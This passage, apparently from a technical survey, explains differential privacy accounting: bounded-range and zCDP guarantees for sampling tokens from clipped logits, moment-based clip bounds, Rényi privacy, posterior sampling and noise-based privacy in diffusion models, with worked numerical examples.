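L(y) = (u(y) − u′(y))/T + ln(W′/W).

The first term lies between −Δ/T and Δ/T because no averaged logit moves by more than Δ. The second term lies in the same range because each part of the sum W′ differs from the matching part of W by a factor of at most e^(Δ/T). The two terms together cannot exceed 2Δ/T.

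This calculation also gives a stronger guarantee, because the second term is the same for every token and only the first can make one token's loss differ from another's. For any pair of neighbouring datasets, all the losses therefore fit in an interval of length 2Δ/T. An ordinary guarantee of ε = 2Δ/T would allow an interval twice as long, from −ε to ε. Durfee and Rogers say a mechanism has η-bounded range if, for each pair of neighbours, its privacy loss stays in some interval of length η, whose position may depend on the pair.

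For example, suppose the temperature is 1 and including one patient's file raises the averaged logit of "angina" by 0.1 and lowers every other logit by 0.1. Then Δ is 0.1 and η is 0.2.

- If "angina" had a probability of 1% without the file, it has 1.22% with it. Its privacy loss is 0.198, and the loss of every other token is −0.002.
- If it had a probability of 50%, it rises to 55%. Its loss is 0.095, and the loss of every other token is −0.105.

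In both cases the losses are exactly 0.2 apart. A token can have a loss near 0.2 only if the losses of the other tokens are near zero.

The interval always includes zero because the probabilities add up to 1 under both datasets, so they cannot all rise or all fall. Therefore, η-bounded range implies pure differential privacy with ε = η. Conversely, pure differential privacy with parameter ε guarantees only 2ε-bounded range.

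### Why a common shift costs nothing

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. If a record raised all the logits by 10, the sensitivity would be 10, but no one could learn anything about the record from the sampled token. Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, therefore calculate ε from the largest change in any score minus the smallest, counting falls as negative. This difference is never more than 2Δ. It equals Δ when a record can move scores in only one direction, as when adding a person to a survey can raise the counts but never lower them. In that case ε is half of what the usual formula gives.

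Clipped logits get no such discount, because a new response can push some averaged logits up by C/m and others down by C/m. Shifting the clipping range to run from 0 to 2C doesn't help. All the changes would then be upwards, but the largest could be 2C/m, so the difference between the largest and the smallest would still be 2C/m. Only the width of the range matters, so the owner can place it wherever it distorts the logits least.

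### From bounded range to zCDP

Bounded range helps when a model releases many tokens. Bun and Steinke proved that any mechanism with pure ε-differential privacy satisfies zCDP with ρ = ε²/2. Cesar and Rogers (2020), in *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating*, proved that η-bounded range gives ρ = η²/8, which is a quarter of Bun and Steinke's value when η = ε. This reduction comes entirely from the analysis, with no change to the mechanism.

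Rogers and Steinke give a short proof. Let P and Q be the output distributions under two neighbouring datasets, and draw the output y from P, so that the privacy loss L is a random number in an interval of length η. The proof relies on Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result, which holds for every number λ:

E[e^(λL)] ≤ exp( λ · E[L] + λ²η²/8 ).

The η²/8 comes from the variance. A random number confined to an interval of length η has a variance of at most η²/4, reached when it equals each endpoint with probability 1/2. A normal distribution with that variance would satisfy the formula with equality.

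The average of e^(−L) is exactly 1, because e^(−L) is Q(y)/P(y), and averaging this over P just adds up the probabilities in Q. Setting λ = −1 in the lemma gives

1 ≤ exp( −E[L] + η²/8 ),

so the mean privacy loss E[L] is at most η²/8. Now set λ = α − 1 for any order α above 1 and use this limit on the mean:

E[e^((α−1)L)] ≤ exp( (α − 1)η²/8 + (α − 1)²η²/8 ) = exp( α(α − 1)η²/8 ).

Dividing the logarithm of the left-hand side by α − 1 gives the Rényi divergence of order α. This divergence is therefore at most α · η²/8, which is the definition of zCDP with ρ = η²/8.

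For sampled tokens η is 2Δ/T, and so

ρ = Δ²/(2T²).

Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a single number uses Δ²/(2σ²) of the privacy budget. By this measure, sampling one token at temperature T uses as much of the budget as publishing one averaged logit with Gaussian noise of standard deviation T, even if the vocabulary has hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### The exact bounds

The formula η²/8 is very accurate for small η but gives a larger ρ than necessary for large η. *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Harrison and Manurangsi, 2025) gives the smallest ρ that holds for every mechanism with η-bounded range, and the exact value for Laplace noise. The table compares these with an earlier exact result, also by Steinke, for pure differential privacy in general. The heading of each column gives the value of ε or η.

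| What is known about the mechanism | Exact ρ | At 0.2 | At 1 | At 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure ε-differential privacy only | ε · tanh(ε/2) | 0.0199 | 0.462 | 3.86 |
| Laplace noise giving ε | ε + e^(−ε) − 1 | 0.0187 | 0.368 | 3.02 |
| η-bounded range | η/(e^η − 1) + ln((e^η − 1)/η) − 1 | 0.0050 | 0.123 | 1.67 |

In each case the exact ρ equals the largest possible mean privacy loss. For pure differential privacy, the worst mechanism gives a yes-or-no answer whose loss is either ε or −ε. At ε = 1, it outputs "yes" 73% of the time under one dataset and 27% under the other. With a bounded range of 1, the worst mechanism also gives a yes-or-no answer, but the probabilities of "yes" are closer, at 58% and 34%. A model choosing between two tokens can reach this worst case, so no tighter formula could cover all softmax sampling.

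At η = 0.2, the simple formula for ρ, η²/8, is within 0.1% of the exact value, so an owner can safely use it. At η = 4 it gives 2 instead of 1.67, and at η = 40 it gives 200 instead of 35.3. The exact formula is of little practical use at η = 40, because a ρ of 35 offers no meaningful protection either.

### A hundred tokens

Suppose an owner generates 100 tokens from private documents. For each token, the model runs on 100 separate documents. The owner clips the resulting logits to the range from −10 to 10, averages them and samples at a temperature of 1. Neighbouring datasets differ by swapping a document for a blank that contributes zero. One document can then move each averaged logit by at most 10/100 = 0.1, so each token has

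- ε = 2 × 0.1/1 = 0.2, and
- ρ = 0.1²/(2 × 1²) = 0.005.

How much the 100 tokens cost in total depends on the accounting:

| Accounting method | Total ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the ε values | 20 | 0 |
| zCDP, using only that each token has ε = 0.2 | 12.5 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Durfee and Rogers' original formula for bounded range | 7.3 | 10⁻⁶ |
| zCDP with ρ = η²/8 | 5.8 | 10⁻⁶ |
| The same, with a tighter conversion to ε | 5.2 | 10⁻⁶ |

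All five rows are valid guarantees for the same text. Simple addition gives the highest total because it covers the case where every token has its maximum loss at once. Steinke calculates that when Laplace noise is added to k values, each with sensitivity 1, the combined loss reaches its maximum only if the noise in every value falls on the same side, which has a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. The totals in the other rows exclude such events, up to a total probability of about one in a million.

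For the 5.8, the ρ values add up to 0.5, and the standard conversion gives 0.5 + √(4 × 0.5 × ln 10⁶). The last row uses the conversion from *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020), which takes the smallest value, over all orders α above 1, of

αρ + ln(1/(αδ))/(α − 1) + ln(1 − 1/α).

Here the best order is about 5.9.

Dong and colleagues found that a fixed privacy budget allows about four times as many exponential mechanisms as general-purpose accounting would, but only if the owner chooses them all in advance. They proved that the privacy loss can be greater when each choice depends on earlier results, as it does in text generation, where the logits for each token depend on the tokens before it. Under zCDP the ρ values add up in both cases, so the totals of 5.8 and 5.2 hold for generated text.

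Even 5.2 is a weak guarantee, since e^5.2 is about 180. For N tokens, the total is

ρ = N · C²/(2m²T²),

so doubling the number of documents or the temperature, or halving the clip bound, lets the owner generate four times as many tokens for the same ρ. To bring the 100 tokens down to ε = 1 with the standard conversion, the owner would need about 535 documents per token instead of 100. The definition of neighbouring datasets also matters. If any other document could take the place of the original, each averaged logit could move by 0.2, and the total of 5.8 would become 12.5.

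Without averaging, ε is far larger. With a single response and the same clip bound and temperature, replacing the document can move a logit from −10 to 10. The sensitivity is 20, so ε = 40 for one token, and the factor e⁴⁰ is more than 10¹⁷. Lowering C or raising T would reduce ε, but it would also make the token probabilities more uniform. The most likely token can be at most e^(2C/T) times as likely as the least likely one, and since ε is 4C/T, that ratio is at most e^(ε/2). At ε = 1 per token, the most likely token could be only 1.65 times as likely as the least likely one, whatever the clip bound and temperature. With m responses the limit rises to e^(mε/2), so averaging over 100 documents allows sensible tokens to be much more likely than the others.

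## What can finite moments guarantee when there is no hard bound?

Clipping gives a value of ε because it puts a hard limit on every response. Many quantities have no natural limit but have finite moments. The k-th moment of a random number X is the average of |X|^k, so the second moment of a number with mean zero is its variance. A finite k-th moment means that extreme values are rare, and the higher k is, the rarer they must be.

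The moments of the probability ratio, which compares how likely an output is under two neighbouring datasets, give a privacy guarantee. The moments of a model's responses, which describe how much the responses vary from record to record, give no such guarantee, but they help an owner choose a clip bound.

### Why finite variance gives no epsilon

Suppose an owner averages 1,000 unclipped responses from a population with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then adds Laplace noise of scale 0.01. If one record's response is 10 instead of 0, the average moves by 0.01 and the privacy loss is at most 1. If the response is 1,000, the average moves by 1 and the loss can reach 100.

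Finite variance does not rule out a rare, very large response, so no fixed amount of noise is enough for every case. A value of 1,000 that occurs once in a million records adds only 1 to the second moment. A value of a million that occurs once in a trillion records also adds 1, but it would raise the privacy loss to 100,000.

δ allows only for the mechanism's own randomness, so it can't cover extreme records just because they are rare. The definition compares the output probabilities for any pair of neighbouring datasets, however unlikely those datasets are. Adjusting the noise to the measured variance doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the amount of noise would then depend on the private records. In *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails*, Lowy (2026) guarantees privacy for arbitrary datasets and uses the moment assumptions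 only to prove that the results are accurate.

### Choosing the clip bound

The owner can restore the guarantee by clipping the responses, and can use moments to decide where to clip. Suppose the k-th moment is at most M^k, so that M has the same units as the responses. If the owner clips each of n responses to [−C, C] and averages them, the sensitivity is 2C/n and the Laplace noise must have scale 2C/(nε).

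Clipping introduces a bias, because it pulls extreme responses towards zero and so shifts the average. To see how large the bias can be, note that whenever |X| exceeds C,

|X| ≤ |X| · (|X|/C)^(k−1) = |X|^k / C^(k−1).

Clipping changes X by less than |X|, and only in these cases, so the bias is at most M^k/C^(k−1). The noise is about C/(nε), leaving out constant factors. A larger C reduces the bias but increases the noise. The two are equal when

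C = M · (nε)^(1/k),

and each is then about M · (nε)^(−(k−1)/k).

For M = 1 and nε = 10,000, the formulas give:

| What the owner knows about the responses | Clip bound C | Bias, at most about | Noise, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second moment at most 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fourth moment at most 1 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Tenth moment at most 1 | 2.5 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| No response exceeds 1 in size | 1 | 0 | 0.0001 |

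Any average of n responses also has a sampling error of about M/√n. If n is 10,000 and ε is 1, this is about 0.01M, and privacy adds about as much error again when the responses have only a finite variance, or about a tenth as much when they have a finite fourth moment.

The best clip bound C affects very few records. A response exceeds C with probability at most M^k/C^k, which equals 1/(nε) at the best C, so the owner clips at most 1/ε responses on average, or one when ε = 1. Kamath, Singhal and Ullman (2020), in *Private Mean Estimation of Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, point out that this clipping is still more aggressive than usual for normally distributed data, where a fairly narrow range already contains every response. With heavier tails, a range wide enough to contain every response would require far too much noise.

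These gains depend on averaging many responses. A service that averages 100 models at ε = 0.2 has an nε of 20. The best C is then about 4.5M, with noise of about 0.22M, if the variance is finite, and about 2.1M, with noise of about 0.11M, if the fourth moment is finite. The stronger assumption roughly halves the noise, but it cannot make up for having so few responses.

A wrong guess about M harms accuracy but not privacy, because the sensitivity is 2C/n whatever the responses are. Suppose the owner assumes a fourth moment of at most 1 and sets C = 10. If M is really 10, the bias can reach about 1, a hundred times the error that the right clip bound would give. If M is really 0.1, the noise is ten times larger than necessary. Guessing too high is therefore safer.

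The owner must not choose C by looking at the largest response, since C would then reveal something about that record. The same problem arises in choosing the centre of the range, because responses may cluster far from zero. Kamath, Singhal and Ullman solve it by using half the responses to find a suitable range privately. Their method divides the plausible values into equal intervals, counts the responses in each, adds noise to the counts and picks the interval with the highest noisy count. It then clips the other half to a slightly wider range around that interval and publishes their noisy average. If the mean could lie anywhere between −R and R, finding the range takes on the order of ln(R)/ε extra responses.

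### Why no private method can do much better

Barber and Duchi (2014), in *Privacy and Statistical Risk*, had already derived the same clip bound and proved that no differentially private method can reduce the error by more than a constant factor. Kamath, Singhal and Ullman express the result as a sample size. With M = 1, an error of at most t requires about

1/t² + 1/(ε · t^(k/(k−1)))

responses, apart from those that the owner uses to find the range. The first term is the ordinary cost of sampling, which is the same for every k from 2 upwards, and the second is the cost of privacy. For t = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the sampling term is 10,000. The privacy term is 100,000 if only the variance is finite, but about 4,600 if the fourth moment is at most 1.

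The proof compares a population in which every response is 0 with one in which a response is 100 with probability 1/10,000 and otherwise 0. The second population has a second moment of 1 and a mean of 0.01. A sample of 10,000 from it contains one nonzero response on average. A private method with ε = 1 must give similar outputs with and without any one record, so it cannot reliably tell the two populations apart, and its estimate will often be wrong by at least 0.005 for one of them. At a smaller ε, the method must hide groups of about 1/ε records, which is why the error depends on nε rather than on n alone. The argument also works for (ε, δ)-differential privacy, even with a fairly large δ.

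Heavy tails reduce accuracy even under a privacy definition much weaker than differential privacy. Barber and Duchi found the same dependence on k under a definition that limits the difference between two probabilities and ignores their ratio. That definition is too weak to be useful. It even allows a mechanism to publish one record chosen at random, because each person's record has only a 1/n chance of exposure.

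Removing the bias would help an owner who combines many private averages, because independent noise tends to cancel and bias doesn't. However, reducing the bias increases the noise. In the example with a finite variance, raising C to 1,000 would reduce the bias from 0.01 to 0.001 but increase the noise from 0.01 to 0.1. *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* (Kamath, Mouzakis and colleagues, 2023) proves that every private method faces this trade-off if δ is small enough. With a finite fourth moment, cutting the bias tenfold increases the noise only about 2.2 times.

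They found an exception for populations that are symmetric around their mean, where clipping can take equal amounts from both sides. An unbiased method with (ε, δ)-differential privacy exists for these populations. But pure differential privacy rules out an unbiased estimate even when the data follow a normal distribution.

When each response is a list of d scores, the owner treats the list as a vector and clips its length, and M limits the vector's typical length. In Barber and Duchi's formulas, nε becomes nε/d for pure differential privacy with Laplace noise, and nε/√(d · ln(1/δ)) for Gaussian noise. With d = 100, nε = 10,000, a finite variance and δ = 10⁻⁶, the error from privacy rises from 0.01 for a single score to about 0.1 with Laplace noise and 0.06 with Gaussian noise.

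Barber and Duchi's lower bound matched their method for pure differential privacy, but it was too low for the (ε, δ) version when d is large. *Better and Simpler Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Statistical Estimation* (2023) gives a stronger bound when the moment limit applies to every direction separately rather than to the length of the list. Lowy found the best possible error, up to logarithmic factors, when the limit applies to the length and each person contributes m records.

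A person's average over m records typically varies by about M/√m, less than a single record does, so the owner can clip it more tightly. But this requires a good estimate of the centre. Lowy's method first finds a rough centre by discarding people whose averages have few others nearby. It then uses a separate group of people for the final average and clips their averages around that centre. It discards no one from this second group, because a few unusual people may contribute a lot to the mean and leaving them out could distort it. The method needs only about 1/ε people, up to logarithmic factors.

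The same dependence on k appears in private training. Lowy's *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2026) shows that the error added by privacy is proportional to (d/(nε))^(1−1/k), where d is now the number of parameters. Under pure differential privacy, however, clipping the gradients is not the best way to achieve this rate.

### How moments of the probability ratio give a guarantee

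Let P and Q be the output distributions under two neighbouring datasets, and let L be the privacy loss of an output drawn from P. The probability ratio is then e^L. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, introduced the moments accountant, which records

ln E[e^(λL)]

for a range of positive values of λ and takes the worst case over all neighbouring datasets. They developed it for DP-SGD, but it applies to any series of private releases.

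The accountant adds these logarithms over the releases. It can do so because the probability ratio for a whole series is the product of the ratios for each release, given the earlier results. At the end, it uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive number can greatly exceed its average:

Pr[L > ε] ≤ E[e^(λL)] / e^(λε).

If the right-hand side equals δ, the privacy loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ, so the series is (ε, δ)-differentially private.

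The moments accountant gave a much smaller ε than earlier accounting did for the same training. Abadi and colleagues considered 10,000 training steps, each using a random 1% of the records and noise with a standard deviation of four times the clip bound. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the moments accountant gave ε = 1.26, while the best general composition theorem gave 9.34. For 40,000 steps, the values were 2.55 and 24.22.

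Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, turned this method into a definition of its own. Setting λ = α − 1 makes the accountant's logarithm equal to (α − 1) times the Rényi divergence of order α. If that divergence is at most r for every pair of neighbouring datasets, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private for every δ between 0 and 1, with

ε = r + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

A limit at a single order is enough. But a small r at a low order can be worth much less than a larger r at a high order. At δ = 10⁻⁶,

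- order 2 with r = 0.5 gives ε = 0.5 + 13.8 = 14.3, and
- order 11 with r = 1 gives ε = 1 + 1.38 = 2.4.

The difference comes from how quickly large ratios become rare. With the order-2 limit, the chance that the ratio exceeds b is at most 1.65/b, which falls to one in a million when b is about 1.65 million. With the order-11 limit, the chance is at most (2.72/b)^10, which falls to one in a million when b is about 10.8. The natural logarithms of these values of b are 14.3 and 2.4.

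*Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) notes that tighter conversions exist. The one from *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* reduces the two results to 12.9 and 2.0, so the first is still a very weak guarantee.

### Which order to use

Low orders give little weight to rare but revealing outputs. Suppose one output has a probability of 0.001 if Alice's record is in the data and is e^10 (about 22,000) times less likely if it isn't. Every other output has almost the same probability either way. The mean privacy loss is only about 0.009, because the revealing output is rare. The Rényi divergence is 3.1 at order 2 and 9.3 at order 11. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the true ε is almost exactly 10, because the revealing output's probability is far above δ.

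A limit on the mean privacy loss alone is a poor guarantee because, as Mironov notes, the mean can be finite even when the Rényi divergence is infinite at every order above 1.

High orders have a drawback too, because the divergence grows with the order. An owner usually calculates r at many orders, converts each result to an ε and keeps the smallest. In the earlier example of 100 generated tokens, where ρ was 0.5 in total, the divergence at order α is at most 0.5α. The best order, about 6.3, gives the ε of 5.8, whereas order 2 would give 14.8 and order 32 16.4. The owner does not have to find the best order exactly. In an example that combined three kinds of mechanism, Mironov compared the best order with the best of 13 fixed ones and found almost no difference.

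Some mechanisms have finite divergence only up to a certain order. Suppose a mechanism adds Gaussian noise whose variance depends on the data, so that the output has a variance of 1.25 with Alice's record and 1 without it, and the same mean either way. The divergence is 0.03 at order 2 but infinite at order 5 and above. Outputs far from the mean are much more likely under the larger variance, and high orders give them too much weight for the average to stay finite. The orders below 5 still give a guarantee for this pair of datasets, with ε of about 3.9 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

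The protection from a Rényi limit also depends on how likely an event already was. Mironov calculates that with r = 0.1 at order 10, an event with a probability of 0.5 under one dataset has a probability of at most 0.586 under its neighbour, an increase of 17%. An event with a probability of one in a million could become more than four times as likely. Under pure differential privacy, the maximum factor is the same for all events.

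### What follows from what

In the table below, the response is the number a model produces before the owner adds noise. "Bounded privacy loss" means one ε bounds the loss for every output and every pair of neighbouring datasets. "Finite moments of the ratio" means that, at each order, one finite limit on the Rényi divergence holds for every pair.

| Starting point | Possible conclusion | Does it follow? |
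|---|---|---|
| Bounded response | Finite moments of the response | Yes. If no response exceeds C in size, the k-th moment is at most C^k. |
| Finite moments of the response | Bounded response | No. Normally distributed responses have finite moments of every order but no maximum. |
| Bounded response | Bounded privacy loss, or finite moments of the ratio | No. A classifier that returns 1 if Alice's record is present and 0 otherwise has an infinite ratio. |
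| Finite moments of the response | Bounded privacy loss, or finite moments of the ratio | No. If an owner adds fixed Gaussian noise to an unclipped average, a sufficiently extreme record can push the divergence above any limit. |
| Bounded privacy loss | Finite moments of the ratio | Yes. The divergence is at most ε at every order. |
| Finite moments of the ratio | Bounded privacy loss | No. Gaussian noise on a clipped average gives a finite divergence at every order, but the privacy loss has no maximum. |
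| Bounded privacy loss, or finite moments of the ratio | Bounded response, or finite moments of the response | No. If a model ignores its private data and draws each response from a Cauchy distribution, the privacy loss is zero, but the responses have no maximum and no finite variance. |

Bounded privacy loss implies somewhat more than the table shows. By a formula that Harrison and Manurangsi quote, pure differential privacy with ε = 1 limits the divergence to 0.74 at order 2 and 0.97 at order 11. The limit approaches ε as the order increases, and Mironov notes that pure differential privacy is the same as a limit of ε at infinite order.

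A finite Rényi divergence at any one order above 1 implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, but the reverse is false. Laplace noise with a large enough maximum size satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, but some outputs at the edge of its range reveal that a record was present, which makes the divergence infinite at every order. The Rényi limit is stricter because it rules out any output that would prove a record was present, however improbable that output is.

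## Can random draws from a bounded model replace added noise?

Sampling a token from clipped logits is private without added noise because the choice of token is random. The same idea can make a whole model private. The owner draws the model's parameters at random, with higher probability for those that fit the private records better, instead of releasing the best-fitting ones.

Bayesian statistics already supplies a distribution to draw from. The owner starts with a prior π(θ), which assigns a plausibility to each possible setting θ of the parameters before seeing any data. The likelihood p(x|θ) is the probability of record x under a model with those parameters. Given a dataset D of n records, the posterior distribution is

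p(θ|D) = π(θ) · p(x₁|θ) · … · p(xₙ|θ) / Z,

where Z makes the total probability 1. Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling*, proposed answering questions from random draws of θ, since the single best answer is deterministic and so cannot be private. Answers computed from a released draw are post-processing and cost nothing more, but each additional draw does.

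### What has to be bounded

The quantity that needs a bound here is the log-likelihood of a record. Wang, Fienberg and Smola (2015), in *Privacy for Free*, proved that if ln p(x|θ) always lies between −B and B, one draw from the posterior is 4B-differentially private, whatever the prior. Suppose a neighbouring dataset D′ has x′ in place of x. The prior and all the other records cancel, so the privacy loss of drawing θ is

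L(θ) = ln p(x|θ) − ln p(x′|θ) + ln(Z′/Z).

The two log-likelihoods differ by at most 2B. As in the proof for sampled tokens, the last term is also at most 2B, so the loss is at most 4B.

Foulds, Geumlek and colleagues (2016) gave a tighter guarantee in *On the Theory and Practice of Privacy-Preserving Bayesian Data Analysis*. If Δ is the largest difference between the log-likelihoods of any two records under the same parameters, the same argument gives ε = 2Δ. This is never larger than 4B, and it is at most 2B when the likelihoods are probabilities, because their logarithms all lie between −B and 0.

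For example, suppose each record is a "yes" or a "no", and the model's only parameter is the probability p of a "yes", which the owner keeps between 0.05 and 0.95. The lowest log-likelihood is ln 0.05, so B is about 3.0 and 4B, the looser bound on ε, is about 12. The largest difference between two records is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, so the tighter form gives ε of about 5.9. This lowers the maximum ratio between the probabilities from 160,000 to 361, which is still a weak guarantee. Both values of ε assume that neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record. If they differ by adding or removing a record, a formula in *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) gives ε of 2.94.

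### Flattening the likelihood

To reach a smaller ε, the owner can raise every likelihood to a power w below 1 before drawing θ. This multiplies every difference between log-likelihoods by w, so w = ε/(2Δ) gives the desired ε. In the two-class example, ε = 1 requires w of about 0.17, and each record then has about a sixth of its original weight. This is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 1/w, or 5.9.

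The price is a less accurate draw. Let V be the smallest variance that an estimate can have in a large sample. A draw from the ordinary posterior has variance 2V, because the posterior is centred on an estimate with variance V and the draw adds another V. Flattening multiplies only the second part by 1/w, so the total becomes

V · (1 + 2Δ/ε).

At ε = 1, the variance in the example is 6.9V. Wang and colleagues derived the formula with 4B in place of 2Δ, which would give 13V, so the tighter privacy proof nearly halves the variance.

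### Where the guarantee runs out

Many common models have no finite B. If p can be 0 in the two-class model, the log-likelihood of a "yes" at that value is minus infinity. Under a normal distribution, the log-likelihood of a record falls without limit as the mean moves away from the record. The owner has to restrict the parameters or the records to get a pure guarantee, but a restriction can exclude the true value. For example, keeping p above 5% excludes a real "yes" rate of 1%.

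More data does not reduce the pure ε either. Suppose all 1,000 records are "no", and a neighbouring dataset has one "yes". A draw of p = 0.95 has a privacy loss of about 5.87, close to the maximum of 5.89. The chance of drawing even a value above 0.9 is less than 1 in 10⁹⁰⁰, but pure differential privacy must cover that loss however improbable the draw. As Foulds and colleagues point out, the owner must therefore flatten the posterior by the same factor at any sample size, so the private draw remains less accurate than an ordinary posterior draw however large the dataset.

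They recommend adding Laplace noise to summary statistics instead. In many standard models the records affect the posterior only through a few totals, such as the number of "yes" answers. Replacing a record changes that count by at most 1, whatever values p can take, so the noise matters less and less as the count grows. For 10,000 records and a true p of 0.3, the formulas give these typical errors:

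| What the owner releases | ε | Standard error of p |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary proportion of "yes" | no guarantee | 0.0046 |
| One draw from the ordinary posterior | 5.9 | 0.0065 |
| One draw from the flattened posterior | 1 | 0.0120 |
| The proportion from a count with Laplace noise | 1 | 0.0046 |

The noisy count also lets anyone compute a whole posterior and draw from it as often as they like.

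Another difficulty is that software can rarely draw from the exact posterior. It usually runs a Markov chain, which changes the parameters in small random steps until their distribution is close to the posterior. Wang and colleagues proved that if the resulting error in the probability of any event is at most β on every dataset, the guarantee keeps its ε but gains a δ of (1 + e^ε)β. With ε = 5.9, the sampler's error has to be below 3 in a billion to keep δ under one in a million. Foulds and colleagues object that it is usually impossible to verify how close a chain is to the posterior. An owner who doesn't rely on convergence has to count the privacy loss from every update, and in their experiments the worst case was 400 times the intended ε.

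### Two sets of experiments

Wang and colleagues tested posterior sampling on logistic regression with two public datasets, Abalone and Adult. One draw from the posterior classified records considerably more accurately than objective perturbation, a leading private method that adds a random term to the training objective. However, they used an approximate sampler and ran it until they were confident it had converged, so the stated ε depends on that judgement. They also tried a sampler that adds noise to each gradient step and accounts for the privacy loss of every step, so its guarantee doesn't require convergence. This sampler often did no better than adding noise to the finished parameters. They attributed this to constants and logarithmic factors in the privacy analysis, whose product can reach a few thousand.

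Foulds and colleagues compared posterior sampling with noisy statistics. In a simulation of the two-class model at ε = 0.1, posterior sampling was more accurate only with about 10 records or fewer. They also tested both methods on the US military logs from Iraq and Afghanistan that WikiLeaks had published, using a model in which each region moves between hidden states from month to month. Noisy statistics gave better predictions of held-out Iraqi entries, especially at small ε. The two methods performed similarly on the Afghan logs, where the typical region had 58 entries a month, compared with 972 in Iraq, so the noise was larger relative to the counts. With noisy statistics and a total ε of 5, the fitted model still showed a shift in most Iraqi regions from explosions and civilian casualties to weapons finds and enemy casualties after the 2007 troop surge.

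### Guarantees without a hard bound

Later work replaces the hard bound with moments. Write c(θ) for ln p(x|θ) − ln p(x′|θ), the part of the privacy loss that varies with θ. Zhou and Liu show that the Rényi divergence between the two posteriors is exactly

D_α = ln E[e^(−c)] + ln E[e^((α−1)c)] / (α − 1),

with θ drawn from the posterior given D. The divergence can be finite even when c has no maximum. If c is never more widely spread than a normal distribution with standard deviation s, in a sense that covers its tails, then one draw satisfies zCDP with ρ = s²/2.

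This changes the conclusion about sample size for some models. Suppose the records follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, all lie in an interval six standard deviations wide, and the owner wants to estimate the mean. With a weak prior and no flattening, ρ is about 18/n, which at δ = 10⁻⁶ gives an ε of about 3.3 for 100 records and 0.32 for 10,000. Replacing a record shifts the posterior's centre by at most 6/n standard deviations of the data, while the posterior's spread shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the shift becomes harder to detect as n grows.

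For logistic regression, the proof bounds ρ by 2R²τ² at any sample size, where R is the maximum input length and τ² is the variance of the normal prior on each coefficient. The bound does not shrink with more data because some datasets contain almost no information about the coefficients, so only the prior limits one record's influence. With R = 1 and τ = 1, ε is about 12.5. Reducing τ to 0.1 lowers ε to about 1.1, but that prior keeps the coefficients close to zero.

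*Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (Das and Drechsler, 2026) applies the same idea to the Fay-Herriot model, which statistical agencies use to estimate figures such as local poverty rates from few survey responses. The model's likelihood is unbounded, so a posterior draw cannot satisfy pure differential privacy. But the draw equals the posterior mean plus normal noise, which makes it a Gaussian mechanism with a finite ρ. In surveys of poverty and smoking, the guarantee depended much more on how unequal the survey weights were than on the number of respondents, because one heavily weighted person can change an estimate substantially. The proof treats the model's variances as fixed, although one of them is normally unknown. An agency that estimates it from the same responses needs a further argument to establish the guarantee.

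The spread of a posterior can itself reveal where records are. Maciazek (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gaussian Process Posterior Sampling*, studies a model that draws an entire curve through the data. The curve varies less near records, and scaling up the randomness hides the curve's height but not this pattern. In a test with 10 training points, a membership inference attack still had some success after such scaling. Its success fell towards the level of random guessing only when stronger regularisation made the curve depend less on each point.

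Two other papers propose alternatives to releasing single draws. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) describes the assumptions behind single-draw release as "very strong" and argues for privately estimating a description of the posterior, which can supply any number of draws. *Large-Sample Bayesian Approximations for Privatized Data* (2026) starts from a noisy summary statistic, draws plausible values of the true statistic, and then draws parameters for each value. The results reflect uncertainty from both the privacy noise and the data.

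### Image generators that already add noise

Diffusion models, which generate most synthetic images, start from pure noise and repeatedly move towards a denoiser's estimate of the clean image, often adding a little fresh Gaussian noise at each step. In *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers*, Cheng, Kim and Park (2026) asked whether this noise protects the training images.

Nobody can calculate the sensitivity of a neural denoiser, so they replaced it with an "empirical denoiser", a weighted sum over the private images themselves in which images closer to the current noisy picture count for more. They clipped each image's contribution to length C and divided the total by the number of images n, so one image can move the result by at most 2C/n. The exact formula also divides by a quantity that depends on the private images, and they replaced it with a constant. At noise level t, a step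 of size h then costs

ρ = 4C²h / (n²t³).

The privacy loss per step rises steeply as t falls, which is when recognisable details appear. When every step used all the private images, generating one recognisable picture required ε of about 200. At ε of about 1, the output looked like pure noise.

To do better, they used a random subset of the private images for each generated picture and, for the late steps, a neural denoiser trained on public images, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee. With subsets of 50 from the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, each private image affects only about one generated picture in 1,000, though it can influence every private step of that picture. For 50,000 generated pictures, the guarantee was ε = 11.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, with an FID of 27.1 (a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better). In their own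 comparison, a privately trained diffusion model had an FID of 8.4 at ε = 10, and another method had 7.9 at ε = 0.67. A version that switched to the public denoiser earlier had an FID of 30.4 at ε = 0.3, which suggests that much of the quality came from the public model.

The guarantee covers this sampler, which uses private images only through the clipped sums. It does not cover an ordinary diffusion model whose neural denoiser was trained on private images, even though that denoiser points in nearly the same direction as the sampler's for about the first half of the process. Cheng and colleagues describe an earlier design by Sehwag and colleagues that uses such denoisers and limits each image's influence through subsample-and-aggregate.

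## Is it better to bound a model's answers or its training steps?

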